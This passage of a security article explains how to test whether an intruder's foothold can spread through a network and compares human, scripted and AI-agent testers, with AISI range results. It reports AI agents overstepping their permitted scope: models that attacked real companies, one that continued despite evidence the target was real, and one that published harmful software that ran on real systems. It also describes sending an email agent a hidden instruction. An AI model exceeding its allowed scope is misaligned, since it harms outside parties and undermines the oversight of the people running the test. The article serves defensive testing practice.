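| 12:30 | Copy the backup account's credential | Opens the alert at 12:40 and resets the technician's password at 12:55 |
| 13:20 | Read the dummy payroll record | Notices nothing |
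| 14:10 | Lose all access | Isolates both machines and revokes every credential stored on them |

The alert came nearly two hours before the testers reached the payroll, but the firm took 2 hours 45 minutes to shut them out. Nobody opened the alert for the first 75 minutes. If someone had opened it immediately and the other steps had taken just as long, the firm would have isolated the machines at 12:55, in time to protect the payroll. Resetting the technician's password achieved little because the testers had another account by then.

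The testers should keep trying their old credentials after the firm revokes them, since tickets and tokens can outlast a password change. The analysts on duty shouldn't know about the test beforehand, or they will watch more closely than usual. But a manager has to know, to be able to stop the test and tell it apart from a real intrusion.

If the analysts catch the testers at the file server, the firm knows its detection worked there but hasn't tested the later steps. It can then give the testers the backup credential and let them continue.

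### Choosing footholds

The obvious footholds to test are the ones intruders are likely to get: an ordinary staff account, an internet-facing server, a container that opens strangers' files, a supplier's access token, or an AI agent that reads outside email. To test the agent, testers need only send it an email with a hidden instruction.

A firm should also test from some machines picked at random, because the people who choose footholds share the blind spots of the people who built the network. But a few random picks can easily miss the dangerous machines. In the example with 100 workstations, 11 footholds still led to domain control after the firm had made its local passwords unique. Testers who start from five random workstations have a 55% chance of missing all 11. Once the firm has split its helpdesk account and only three dangerous workstations remain, the chance of missing all three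 is 86%.

Testers can use an attack graph to find the footholds that are probably dangerous. They should also try a few that the graph shows as safe. If they can spread from one of those, the graph is missing an edge.

### Why one failed attack proves little

Testers may also fail to spread from a foothold even when spreading is possible. If an attacker succeeds in 30% of attempts, a single test will miss the problem 70% of the time. Even ten failures in ten independent attempts give 95% confidence only that the true success rate is below about 26%. That figure applies to the same kind of attacker on the same network, and both soon change.

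When the testers fail to reach a system, the reason is more useful to the firm than the failure itself. If they report that the new administrative tiers blocked the technician's account from the file server, the firm can check that the same rule applies to every other server. The firm learns very little if they report that they ran out of time.

### Human testers, scripts and AI agents

Tests of whether a foothold can spread can be run by people, by scripts or, more recently, by AI agents. A scripted simulation performs a fixed list of intruder actions, often taken from a catalogue such as ATT&CK, and records which ones the defences block or detect.

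| | Human testers | Scripted simulations | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Can follow a surprising route, but only a few in the time they have | Only the steps somebody has written | Can try many routes and invent steps, but may stall |
| Cost | Days of specialists' time | Little per run, plus upkeep of the scripts | Often tens or hundreds of dollars per run in model fees, plus supervision |
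| Repeatability | Depends on who does it | High | Varies, so one run is not enough |
| Main risk | A mistake on a fragile system | A step that harms a machine its author never considered | Leaving the permitted area, quickly and without realising it |

Scripts work well for weekly checks that an attack path the firm has closed is still closed. People are the better choice on live systems because somebody has to notice when the next step of a test might stop something like the payroll run.

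For now, the safest way to test with an AI agent is to run it on a copy of the system. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, had several models search a staging copy of its own research platform for two weeks. AISI fixed several problems as a result, including a cloud setting that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. But a copy has one serious gap, because nobody works on it. No technician leaves a credential in its memory, so the path from Marta's computer to the file server might not exist there.

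### The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The best known, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines on four subnets. An attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

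In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). In May, it reported results for a newer version of the model and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

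| Model | Report | Complete attacks | Average steps, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | – |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 | 17 |

With only ten attempts each, the two versions of Mythos Preview would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time even if both had a true success rate of 45%. But the newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which the earlier one never had, in 3 of 10 attempts, so the improvement is probably real.

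By August, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) had reported that four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3 completed it only once, but that success matters because its developer, Moonshot AI, planned to release it as an open-weight model. Anyone can download and run such a model, and the developer cannot monitor or withdraw the copies.

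The attacks are also cheap, costing far less than twenty hours of a specialist's time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a full-length attempt at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, though neither is among the models reported to have finished the range.

The Last Ones is an easy target. AISI deliberately built an attack path into the range, which has no defenders or defensive software, and models aren't penalized for setting off alerts. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody has given it access. Many firms still have networks like that. At those firms, a foothold should count as a likely route to the whole network, even if the intruder has little skill.

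### Zero Energy, a network with no planted path

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The range imitates a company that does sensitive research. SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. It has three separate Active Directory installations, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automatic security software on its machines. Nobody deliberately built in a route to the target. The NCSC's reviewers found no complete route, according to a second-hand account in Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

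The attacker had to recover the password hash of the research network's chief administrator account. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models did so in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
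| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, so if AISI had tested only that model, the network would have looked contained even though it had paths an intruder could use to spread.

However, an error in the range's router let the models contact protected internal services from their starting machine, when they should first have had to take over machines on the outside, though they still had no login credentials. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as saying that the models had therefore started "from a position of assumed compromise". The next version will test one start outside the network and one inside. Until then, the result shows what the models can do after a foothold, but is little evidence of whether they could have gained one. It also shows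 why reviewing a design can't replace testing the network itself, since the models attacked the network as AISI had built it, including the router error.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the defences missing from the range. No human or AI responded to alerts. Credential Guard, which protects login secrets in Windows, was switched off because it didn't work well on the simulated hardware, and the machines lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network also had no cloud services, no real users and none of the old systems that most firms accumulate. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards.

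Some of these differences made the range easier than a real company, and others made it harder. Old systems and careless users tend to make an intruder's work easier, and the NCSC thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The most important difference is that the range had no response team. Diario TI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes, so even the engineering firm would have time to act if it noticed the intruder early enough. The NCSC says the test gives no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

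The NCSC advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. I would treat old test reports the same way, particularly those with no findings.

### The model and its supporting software

An AI tester is a model plus a program, often called a scaffold, that runs the commands the model chooses, returns the output to the model and may keep notes. To find out how much each contributes, researchers have to change one and keep the other the same.

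AISI's range results mostly compare models. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models on Zero Energy is far too large to be luck, and most of it probably comes from the models themselves. Other results show how much the set-up matters. Six of AISI's shorter tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time. Without the limit, it solved the sixth every time too.

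AISI used a simple scaffold for those tasks and says this understates what models can do. But its range results don't compare the same model on two scaffolds, so they can't show how much a better scaffold would help. The reason for a failure is also often unclear. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan. Better note-keeping might fix the second problem, so a defender shouldn't rely on a stall being permanent.

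Irregular, the company behind the MegaCorp experiments, tests similar skills. Its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved 7 of 11 long scenarios but had clear limitations in coordinating a long attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% and GPT-6 Astra 100% in a set of shorter network exercises. Those exercises were too easy to separate the models, so the two scores alone make them look nearly equal.

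GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on Irregular's evasion exercises, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model was much better at getting through a network but hardly better at avoiding notice, which neither AISI range measured. This is somewhat encouraging for firms with good monitoring. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, while AISI describes the Zero Energy network as hardened. The two organisations' tests had different targets, and "hardened" has no agreed meaning, so a firm reading such a report should check which defences were running.

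### Tests that reached real companies

In 2026, AI models attacked real organisations during several of Irregular's tests. The targets were supposed to be fictional, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. Irregular typically tells a model that it is in a safe environment and should do whatever is necessary to reach its goal, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?*

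Models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into real systems. OpenAI's model attacked a website that happened to have the same name as its fictional target. These incidents were separate from the break-in at Hugging Face, although that break-in prompted Anthropic to review its own records.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). It found three incidents, involving six runs and three organisations:

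- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 entered a company that shared its name with a fictional one. Each time it came across evidence that the system was real, and each time it continued. In two of the runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site, and the software ran on 15 real systems. The model had considered that it might be on the real internet and talked itself out of it.
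- In one run, an internal research model could not reach its intended target. It scanned about 9,000 systems on the internet and got into a company's application.

Six runs in 141,006 is a low rate, about one in 23,500, but a laboratory testing on this scale should expect such events, and each one can harm people who never agreed to take part. The models' behaviour also made some sense given their instructions, because a model that has been told everything around it is simulated can explain away any sign that it isn't.

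Google's model seems to have behaved better after it got in. SC Media reports that, according to a Google executive, Gemini stopped hacking at that point and Google had told all three companies. But that test took place in May, and Irregular didn't tell the four AI companies about the problem until late July, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). Irregular regards the breaches as a single issue. Its 14 August account gives no total, and Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused it of making several compromises sound like one.

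### Conditions for a safe automated test

An automated test needs a written scope that lists the systems the agent may attack, those it may not, the permitted hours and the people who gave permission. Fictional companies should have domain names that nobody can register, such as those ending in ".test", which are reserved for testing.

AI agents can exceed the scope of a test even when their instructions state it. In an AISI test that began on 25 July 2026, the instructions named the permitted networks and several forbidden systems. According to OpenAI, AISI found 19 cases of models going beyond that scope, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest by another company's models. All 19 cases occurred inside controlled ranges.

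The network therefore has to enforce the scope. A firewall that the agent cannot change should block every connection except those to permitted systems, and staff should test it by trying some forbidden connections before the agent starts. Irregular and AISI both test AI models professionally, and both misconfigured a network. AISI's router error did no harm outside the range because AISI had also cut off internet access, which is a good reason for having two barriers. The credentials in the test should work nowhere else and expire when the test ends.

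Someone also has to monitor the agent while it runs. Anthropic found its incidents by searching old records, after the damage was done. No person can read everything that hundreds of agents write, but software can raise an alarm whenever an agent tries to contact a system outside the scope. That attempt should pause the run even if the firewall blocked it.

The stop procedure has to work without the agent's cooperation, since Claude Opus 4.7 continued after identifying its target as real. One named person should have the authority to stop the test and should have practised cutting the agent's network connection, revoking its credentials and then shutting it down. The firm should decide in advance what triggers a stop. OpenAI's staff saw their agents misusing an internal service two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and let the run continue.

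Stopping the agent does not undo what it has done. Mythos 5's software stayed on the public site for about an hour, and it would have kept running on other people's machines even if the model had been switched off. The testers need a record of every account, file and setting the agent changed, and contact details for anyone whose systems it might reach by mistake.
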